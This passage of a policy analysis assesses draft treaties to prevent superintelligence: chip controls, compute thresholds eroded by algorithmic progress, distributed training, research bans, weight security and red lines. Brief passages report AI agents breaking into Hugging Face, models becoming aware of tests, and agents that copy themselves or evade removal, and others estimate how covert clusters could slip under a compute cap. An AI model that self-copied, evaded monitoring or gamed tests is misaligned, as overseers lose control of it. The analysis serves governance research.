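| Ultraviolet printing machines | ASML | Stop sales and repairs to factories outside the regime |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Limit supply to makers of registered chips |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung well behind | Record every AI chip that leaves the factory |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD, Huawei | Build in features that report a chip's location or use |
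| Data centres | Cloud and AI companies | Register the chips and admit inspectors |

Outsiders can already make decent estimates of how many chips companies ship. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s. A regime would need a far more exact count, because if 1% of that quarter's shipments went missing, whoever had them could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

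Watching only the AI companies would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power. Cloud companies, other businesses, governments and universities hold the rest.

The supply can also grow very quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that the world's AI computing capacity has increased a thousandfold since the start of 2022. One reason is that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are still worth finding even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside monitoring, whatever their share of the total.

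The bottlenecks may not last for fifty years. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia did not exist fifty years ago. China is already building its own supply chain, in which SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with older printing machines. If China joined the regime, its factories would be under the same controls as everyone else's, but if it later left, those factories would let it keep making AI chips without TSMC.

### What US export rules have shown

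The United States has used these bottlenecks against China since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell it the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules also apply to many foreign factories because those factories use American technology. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

Companies quickly designed chips to fit the rules. The 2022 limits applied to chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia produced the H800, an H100 with slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model underlying its R1, which became famous in early 2025. In October 2023, the Commerce Department covered the H800 by limiting processing power itself, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limit.

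Others broke the rules. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and the newer H200s, perhaps 5,000 chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without breaking any rule on sales.

US export policy has also changed with politics. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case. Such shifts are a poor precedent for a control regime that has to last for decades.

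Export rules still show that a few governments can make advanced chips scarce and expensive for a very large country. But they control only who gets the chips. An American company that buys them legally may train a model of any size, and a treaty against superintelligence would also have to limit the size of the models such companies train.

### What two draft treaties would forbid

MIRI's draft agreement would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

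The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have stopped both. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models.

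The 16-chip rule supports the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP better than it supports the monitoring of runs above 10²². Sixteen H100s at half speed perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so they would need four years to reach 10²⁴ but only about two weeks to pass 10²². Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore finish a run that needs approval before anyone had a reason to check.

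An earlier draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has the same ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but starts regulation lower, at 10²¹. It is stricter about existing models, since states would have to forbid possessing and using any system above the cap as well as developing one. In 2023, that would have meant switching off GPT-4. Its hardware rules are weaker because states would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate the details of outside inspection later.

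The cap in Miotti's draft counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take less work, so a developer could argue that the cap did not apply to it. Counting every operation equally would also be a problem, because the same chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. On the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov writes that chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones on older Nvidia hardware and 4.4 times as fast on the new Rubin chips. A treaty would need a conversion rate for each type of number, and somebody would have to update the rates for new hardware.

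### How better methods erode a threshold

Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed threshold every year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years, and so would need no approval. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models from different years, and estimates that the fall is about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same reduction would take about 2.6 years.

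To find out when a small cluster becomes dangerous, suppose that a model takes *C* FLOP today, that a cluster can perform *B* FLOP in a year, and that better methods divide the computation needed by *g* every year. The cluster will be able to train an equally capable model within a year after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *g* years.

For a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the results are:

| What changes | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
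|---|---|---|
| The model drops below 10²⁴ FLOP and escapes the ban | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixteen H100s can train it in a year | 5.4 years | 3.3 years |
| One H100 can train it in a year | 8.0 years | 4.9 years |
| It drops below 10²² FLOP and needs no approval | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

Under a treaty that took effect now, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could start such a run in 2032 at the slower rate, or in 2030 at the faster one, and finish it a year later. Within a decade, a person could do it at home with a single H100, which costs about $31,000.

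Models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today are not superintelligent, and superintelligence may need much more computation. But each extra factor of ten delays the date when 16 H100s would be enough by only about 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 at the faster. If superintelligence would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, a thousand times as much, 16 H100s would be enough about twelve years from now at the slower rate, or seven at the faster.

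The cap would keep even a 10²⁶ model out of reach of those 16 chips until 2076 only if methods became no more than about 13% more efficient each year. A cap on computation alone therefore can't be expected to last fifty years unless progress in methods slows dramatically.

The threefold trend must slow at some point, because if it ran for fifty years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take one or two operations. The human brain offers a rough idea of how far methods could go. A common estimate is that it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, though this could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Thirty years of learning at that speed comes to about 10²⁴ operations, which is MIRI's limit. The comparison leaves out everything that evolution had already built into the brain, but it gives no reason to expect that the trend will stop while training still takes more compute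 than a small cluster can supply.

Miotti's cap would already have had this problem. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 2026 would match a 2023 run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. If it improved sixfold each year, the same run would match a 2023 run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How fast methods are improving

The true rate is hard to measure, partly because the result depends on which models researchers compare. If an early model was inefficient, later ones look like a great advance.

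The NanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem by keeping the task fixed. Volunteers compete to train the same small language model on the same hardware as fast as they can. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. That is a speedup of nearly sixfold a year over roughly two years. Not every trick for a small model works on a large one. Some methods also save much more in large runs, so a small cluster could gain less than the overall average suggests.

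Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another discovery of that size would bring every date in the table forward with little warning.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model can advance the frontier and still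 fall below it.

Kaplan also said that public estimates of how much computation Claude models used have typically been too high. If so, researchers who relied on those estimates attributed too much progress to computation, and methods may have improved faster than they thought. Some outsiders might have expected this from a note by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. It said Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

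LessWrong user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the news really bad for agreements that rely on checking computation. For instance, the deal in *AI 2040* makes better algorithms public because it assumes that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the scenario assumed, and the pause therefore shorter.

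Nesov's reply in the same discussion is more reassuring. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, not all, and its strongest may have taken more compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then cut the compute required by a factor of three, so another developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. That would take 16 H100s 400 years at half their peak speed, the standard assumption. This estimate applies only to today, however, and the table above shows how quickly the time can fall from 400 years to one.

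OpenAI's data also suggest faster progress, though less clearly. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, meaning the logarithm of their perplexity on a set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast, with an uncertainty range of four to ten times. Radar Digital notes that measured capability did not speed up to match.

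Loss can fall because of more computation as well as better methods, so we can't infer from the acceleration how fast a compute cap would erode. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only in small part to automation. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), suspects in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Mowshowitz mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. gw's explanation seems quite plausible, and if it is right, the steep fall will not last.

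AI itself may speed up the improvement in methods. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. If methods alone improved twice as fast, the yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold, and 16 H100s could train today's 10²⁶-FLOP model after 2.7 years instead of 5.4.

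### Training spread over many sites

Someone with several small clusters might not have to wait, because they could train one model across all of them. Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With eight groups, it worked as well as ordinary training and sent 500 times less data.

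Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above MIRI's threshold for monitoring. But a 10²⁶ FLOP run would be well over a thousand times larger, and training larger models requires exchanging more data between sites.

Splitting a training run across small clusters could make it much harder to find, though it would not make the run legal under MIRI's draft, because the threshold applies to the whole run. Four clusters of 16 H100s, for about $2 million in total, could break the ban within a year, and 400 such clusters, for about $200 million, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Each cluster would draw about 20 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, so nobody would spot one from its electricity use.

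The buyer would still need to obtain about 6,400 chips for the larger project, so tracking every chip from the factory onwards is a better defence than searching for suspicious buildings. A scattered project also loses some efficiency and involves more people, any of whom might talk. These obstacles matter a lot at 10²⁶ FLOP, but much less once better methods have reduced the project from 400 clusters to four.

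### Capability gained after pretraining

A developer can also make a model much more capable without a larger pretraining run. Reasoning models learn, through rewards for correct answers, to write out their working before they reply. Anthropic scores its own and other companies' models on an index that combines many tests. Some of the results from Kaplan's post appear in a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

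| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but are far more capable. The evaluations used somewhat different settings, but the gaps are too large for that to fully explain them. Epoch AI similarly found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

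A treaty can count the computation for this later training towards the threshold, as Anthropic does in its own figures. Inference is more difficult to cover, because a model may solve harder problems if its user lets it run for longer, without any further training. Developers can also train a small model on material written by a larger one. Unless the rules count the computation that produced this material, they will understate the computation behind the smaller model.

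Scher and colleagues accept that the limits they propose mainly prevent training. If an AI that could do catastrophic harm already existed, a regime would also have to control inference, which would need more invasive measures. They see this as a reason to stop early. Their draft dates from November 2025, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face the following summer, which suggests that some of the time for an early stop has gone.

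The 16-chip limit would incidentally give some protection here. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, a little less than the 1.5 terabytes Kimi K3 takes up, so nobody could run that model entirely in the memory of an unmonitored cluster without compressing it first. People do compress models, though, which usually reduces their quality somewhat.

### Slowing the erosion

The threefold and sixfold rates come from a period when companies were buying computing power as fast as they could. Much of it went into experiments, because researchers have to test their ideas to find out which ones work. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress in methods is proportional to

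(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If research labour, whether from people or AI, stays the same and research computing falls by 90%, the formula implies that methods improve at 35% of their former speed. A threefold yearly improvement would become about 1.5-fold, and it would take 15 years instead of 5.4 before 16 H100s could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶-operation model. So a regime that limits experiments as well as large training runs could last much longer than the simple calculation suggests. But to slow progress to 13% a year, it would have to remove more than 99% of research computing, and the formula, which is a guess even for ordinary conditions, shouldn't be trusted for so large a cut. A regime could also reduce the labour by restricting the research itself, as MIRI proposes.

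A cap on training runs would help for a while even if research didn't slow. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improved threefold a year, the combined effect would equal a fifteenfold yearly increase in computation. Freezing the size of training runs would leave only the improvement in methods, or about 40% of the former pace on a logarithmic scale. If methods improved sixfold a year, about half would remain. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes a larger share of overall progress to methods, perhaps 60% or 80%, in which case a cap would do less. On any of these figures, a cap would gain some years, compared with the weeks or months that Lifland expects from the companies' current proposals.

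### Lowering the thresholds

A treaty can lower its limits as methods improve. Miotti's draft requires the parties to review the cap at least once a year and states that dangerous AI will need less computation over time. This works well for a few years. But if methods keep improving threefold a year, then after ten years the parties would have to forbid a run that a single H100 finishes in nine and a half hours to keep AI limited to what 10²⁴ FLOP can do today. If methods improve sixfold a year, that run would take 33 seconds.

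Long before that, the limits would apply to universities, hospitals and people with gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The parties would also have to lower the cap on time. If they needed five years to agree on each revision, methods could improve 243-fold between revisions at the slower rate. One party could also block a revision because its own companies were about to benefit.

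### Capability tests as triggers

Limits could depend on what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. Miotti's draft lets states add such limits, based on test scores or dangerous capabilities. It also requires them to forbid human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they take. A limit on capability does not weaken as training becomes more efficient, since a model that can design a virus is equally dangerous whether it took 10²⁶ FLOP to train or 10²².

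One option is to limit how low a model's pretraining loss can go. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers can watch the loss during training and stop at a set value, and they can't get around the limit by using a better algorithm. But a cap on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears could teach models to chase rewards in harmful ways. Companies also measure loss on different texts, and could choose ones that make their models appear to be within the limit. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rivals, because a shared test set would need to stay secret from everyone who trains on similar data.

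Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. This is a better basis for judging a model than any single number, but the results are more open to dispute, so governments that distrust one another may struggle to agree on what they mean.

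Tests of finished models also come late, because a model that fails already exists, so someone can steal it, and it may have caused harm during the test. Testing regularly during training, for example each time the computation doubles, would help, but a capability can appear between two tests. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's larger new models do better on the company's automated checks for misalignment, but that Kaplan warns these results are harder to interpret because the models are more aware of the tests.

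Using both kinds of limit is probably best. A low compute threshold would determine which developers have to submit to testing, and the test results would determine what they may do next. If methods improved faster than expected, the tests might reveal it while there was still time to lower the threshold. This would work for developers that register their projects. But a developer that hides 16 chips in a warehouse will not submit its model for testing, and only the shortage of unmonitored chips and the state of knowledge about how to use them would limit what it could do.

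## Controlling research, model weights and dangerous uses

A regime that controls only hardware leaves out research, model weights and how people use AI. How much somebody can do with 16 hidden chips depends on what they know about training AI. Someone who steals or downloads a finished model doesn't have to train one, and a government that connects existing AI to its missiles doesn't break any limit on training.

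### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting AI research. First, steady improvement in methods makes ever smaller clusters dangerous, until inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Second, a sudden advance like the transformer could do the same with little warning. Third, researchers might find a way to build powerful AI without deep learning, the training of large neural networks that all of today's frontier models rely on. That approach might need far fewer chips, so limits on computation would not stop it.

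The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways to make them. A technical body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must ban. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the banned research. The draft would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling.

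MIRI thinks states could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six well-known models, allowed for companies that don't publish contributor lists, and estimated that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The group that matters most may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

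A small field is easier to watch, but it also means a secret project needs few people. Luan's 150 would be about 3% of the 5,000. They are probably among the best-known in the field, so colleagues would notice if many of them disappeared from view.

Inspectors would look for people doing forbidden research and for its results. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to show them its code, which could use only methods from an approved list. A new method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. This check works only on runs that developers declare, and researchers can test many ideas well below 10²² FLOP. The NanoGPT volunteers found dozens of improvements with runs that lasted minutes.

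### What earlier research limits achieved

The United States has restricted research before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot.

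At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines limiting their own research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The guidelines prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

Both were easier cases than AI. Somebody who learns how to build a nuclear bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas better AI methods reduce the need for chips, which are the scarce material for AI. At Asilomar, scientists gave up some experiments and continued the rest of their work, but MIRI would stop the main line of AI research. Much of the relevant knowledge is also already spread across private companies.

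Cryptography is a closer match, because it too consists of ideas and software that people can send anywhere. The US government classed it as a military technology and held back its private development and use until 1996. Encryption now protects ordinary shopping and banking, so the limits delayed its spread but didn't prevent it. A ban on AI research might also achieve only a delay, though that could still be valuable if people used the time to make AI safe.

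Governments can also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994 an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, so they had less reason to sell their skills. The same approach would cost much more for AI researchers, whose employers pay them far better than Soviet laboratories paid physicists.

If somebody made a forbidden discovery anyway, a regime would have to keep it from spreading. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways AI methods can leak, including casual conversations and screens that other people can see. To protect a method against the most capable states, a company might need isolated buildings, government vetting, and limits on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to, conditions that few scientists would accept willingly.

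### Freedom, vagueness and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A government that tracks scientists' jobs and interviews them about their work could use the same powers against its critics. They reply that superintelligence built without rules would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That reply is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is fifty years away, scientists would live under the controls for decades before anyone was close to building it.

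The boundaries of the ban are also vague. A better algorithm for adjusting a model's weights could help both a hospital's scan-reading software and a frontier model. MIRI would let its technical body rule on such cases, much as American officials decide what counts as a nuclear secret. The body's director could move the boundary immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text prepared for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the decision to a majority of a fifteen-member council.

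A vague rule gives power to whoever interprets it. If each superpower could veto an interpretation, either could protect methods that its own companies rely on. With majority voting, other countries could outvote both superpowers, which might then refuse to join.

A ban could mean losing large benefits. People could still use existing models and build specialised ones, but they would go without better general-purpose models. OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics came from a language model, and similar models might speed up medicine. Supporters of a ban can answer that a delay only postpones these benefits, while extinction would end them. That is true for humanity as a whole, but patients who die during the delay would miss the benefits entirely.

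A ban might also slow safety research, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better usually makes it more useful too. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but it would probably need wider ones, and people could use each exception to disguise forbidden work.

### When AI does the research

Watching researchers works less well if AI does much of the research. A few loyal engineers with thousands of AI agents might replace a large laboratory, and inspectors cannot interview the agents or track their job changes as they can with human researchers. METR thinks AI doing research probably already explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if AI could automate much of AI development, controls would have to cover inference as well as training.

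The agents still need chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" in 2026 using about eight times the total effective computing power of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A regime that had registered the large clusters could forbid their owners from using them for AI research.

Controls on using AI agents for AI research would be hard to check. With current methods, inspectors can connect chips with slow cables, which makes them nearly useless for large training runs but still lets them run existing models. But inspectors can't use slow cables to tell whether an agent is repairing a website or improving a training algorithm. They would need to see what the agents were doing, including work on private code and military projects.

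A regime might do better to limit experiments. In Greenblatt's formula for the speed of AI research, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if computing power stays the same. A regime could cancel out that speedup by cutting research computing power by 94%. The formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that automation weakens a research ban without making it useless. The ban would depend less on watching people and more on controlling chips, even though it was meant to support chip controls.

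### Protecting weights from theft

Limits on research do nothing about models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had public weights. Since nobody can delete every copy, the draft would forbid more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model from before the agreement, to stop people from making these models much more capable. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for 8-bit training, sixteen H100s would reach that limit in about ten weeks, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could break it.

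Theft of model weights can't be undone, and the developer may not know who has the copy. The thief doesn't need the large training run that inspectors might have noticed, and may also learn from the weights how the developer made the model.

In 2024, researchers at RAND and the security company Irregular identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined five levels of security, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 should stop organised criminals and some dishonest employees, and level 5 is for developers that are top targets of the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier companies were only between levels 2 and 3. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a determined state could steal most frontier models.

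Engineers are working on the highest security level. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built facility that runs models behind one-way data links.

A treaty could require level 5 protection for any model with certain dangerous abilities, and forbid developers to finish training one until that protection was ready. But a data centre designed to keep foreign states out would also have to admit foreign inspectors. MIRI's draft lets inspectors examine code and data under supervision but not take away any storage device. That would prevent the simplest thefts, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas they had seen.

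### Open release and the case for it

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, but users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless".

A developer can instead try not to teach the model dangerous skills. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed material about cyberattacks from its training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, compared with 90.5% for a version without these precautions. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so the method made the release less dangerous but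 did not stop Moonshot's models from getting better at hacking.

There is a good case for open model weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged governments not to prohibit open weights, writing that they help defenders find and repair weaknesses. For example, CBS News reports that when Hugging Face was attacked that month, the company used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. Open models also make people less dependent on a few companies.

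Some opponents of a ban doubt that it would work. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that enforcement would be futile, and that society should prepare for a world in which anyone can download powerful AI without guardrails. It also argues that current Chinese open-weight models are not capable enough to do much damage. The argument for preparation is strong as long as that remains true, but it fails for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe before the defences were ready.

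A company can delay publishing a model's weights, but it cannot take them back once they are public. So a sensible rule would allow most releases and delay only models that fail certain tests. Before running these tests, testers would have to remove the model's safeguards and train it for harmful tasks, because somebody will do both once the weights are public. During the delay, defenders could use the model to find and repair weaknesses.

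### China's draft export controls

China has been the main source of powerful open-weight models, but its government is now considering limits. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But on 16 October, two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI.

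Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to export the weights or core private technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains them:

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training | No released model; the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least two trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 |
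| Among the world's ten best on some measure, such as performance or use | Depends on the ranking |

The second condition is useful to a country with few chips, because its companies often build very large models that use only a small share of their weights for each answer. Counting FLOP makes these models look weaker than they are. But a company could choose to give a model just under two trillion weights.

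Some exports would be illegal even with a licence. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists among them AI that is highly successful at carrying out cyberattacks, escaping closed test environments, or copying itself.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, including published weights and research. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government also promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. Chinese companies can go on publishing as before if approval is a formality, but if officials sometimes refuse it, the state could stop a dangerous release. The draft also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

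China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but ChinaTalk thinks many of the controls, including those on frontier models, are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. The controls would restrict what leaves China, not what Chinese companies build, and the Chinese government could relax them on its own at any time. They could still become a starting point for a shared rule on weights, since their FLOP threshold is the same as California's.

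### The call for red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, strongly enforced limits that AI must not cross. More than 300 have now signed, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not agreed on such limits. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted at the time that agreement would be difficult, largely because of American opposition.

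The text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines names no specific red lines, but its website gives examples without endorsing any of them. Some are about how people use AI, such as for mass surveillance or deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and others are about what AI systems do, such as copying themselves without permission.

This distinction affects who has to obey. A police force can comply with a ban on mass surveillance by not using AI for it, but a ban on self-copying requires the developer to build an AI system that will not copy itself, even if a user asks it to or copying would help it finish a task.

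Some red lines are much clearer than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, contrasts self-copying, which people can observe, with "power-seeking", which is hard to separate from ordinary work. An agent that asks for a faster computer to finish a calculation is in a sense seeking power. The campaign's example on weapons of mass destruction is similarly unclear, because it would prohibit AI systems that "facilitate" their development, and a model that explains basic chemistry well could do that slightly.

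### Testing before release

The OECD article proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will not cross a red line, just as nuclear power station operators must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely. It concedes that developers of today's language models probably cannot do this. Nobody understands the models well enough, and people keep finding new ways to trick them.

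Ordinary testing cannot prove that a model will not fail. If a model passes *n* random tests without a failure, a developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After a million such tests, that limit is three in a million, so a model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Attackers also search for requests that make the model fail, so the failure rate in actual use could be much higher.

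A strict demand for proof would therefore amount to a ban on most advanced AI until somebody invents a different kind. The article accepts this and argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs rather than what developers can manage. That standard is reasonable for red lines on which survival depends, but for a ban on AI that pretends to be human, a low failure rate and fines for careless companies would be enough.

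Tests before release also come too late to prevent harm that a model does during development, as happened at Hugging Face. According to Transformer, the Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A treaty would need to include a similar power, and rules about how well a developer must isolate a model before testing it.

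### Limits on autonomous agents

One of the campaign's examples would forbid AI systems that people cannot immediately switch off after losing control of them. Another would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission. Chinese and Western scientists had already supported a similar limit in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

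An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing. A useful rule would also require monitoring that raises an alarm within minutes, and would limit each agent to the computers and accounts it needs for its task.

Open weights make both rules difficult. Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of Kimi that somebody else is running. An agent built on a public model may be able to download its own weights and start another copy wherever it finds enough chips. If a treaty counts such an agent as "able to copy itself", it would ban many open-weight agents that are harmless today. If the rule covers only unauthorised copying, it applies only after an agent has misbehaved. A better rule would forbid releasing any agent that copies itself in tests and is capable enough to evade people who try to remove it.

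### Nuclear weapons and other military decisions

Human control of nuclear weapons is the red line closest to agreement, since the United States and China have both accepted it in principle. Both also have their own reason to comply, because no leader wants to hand AI the decision to start a nuclear war.

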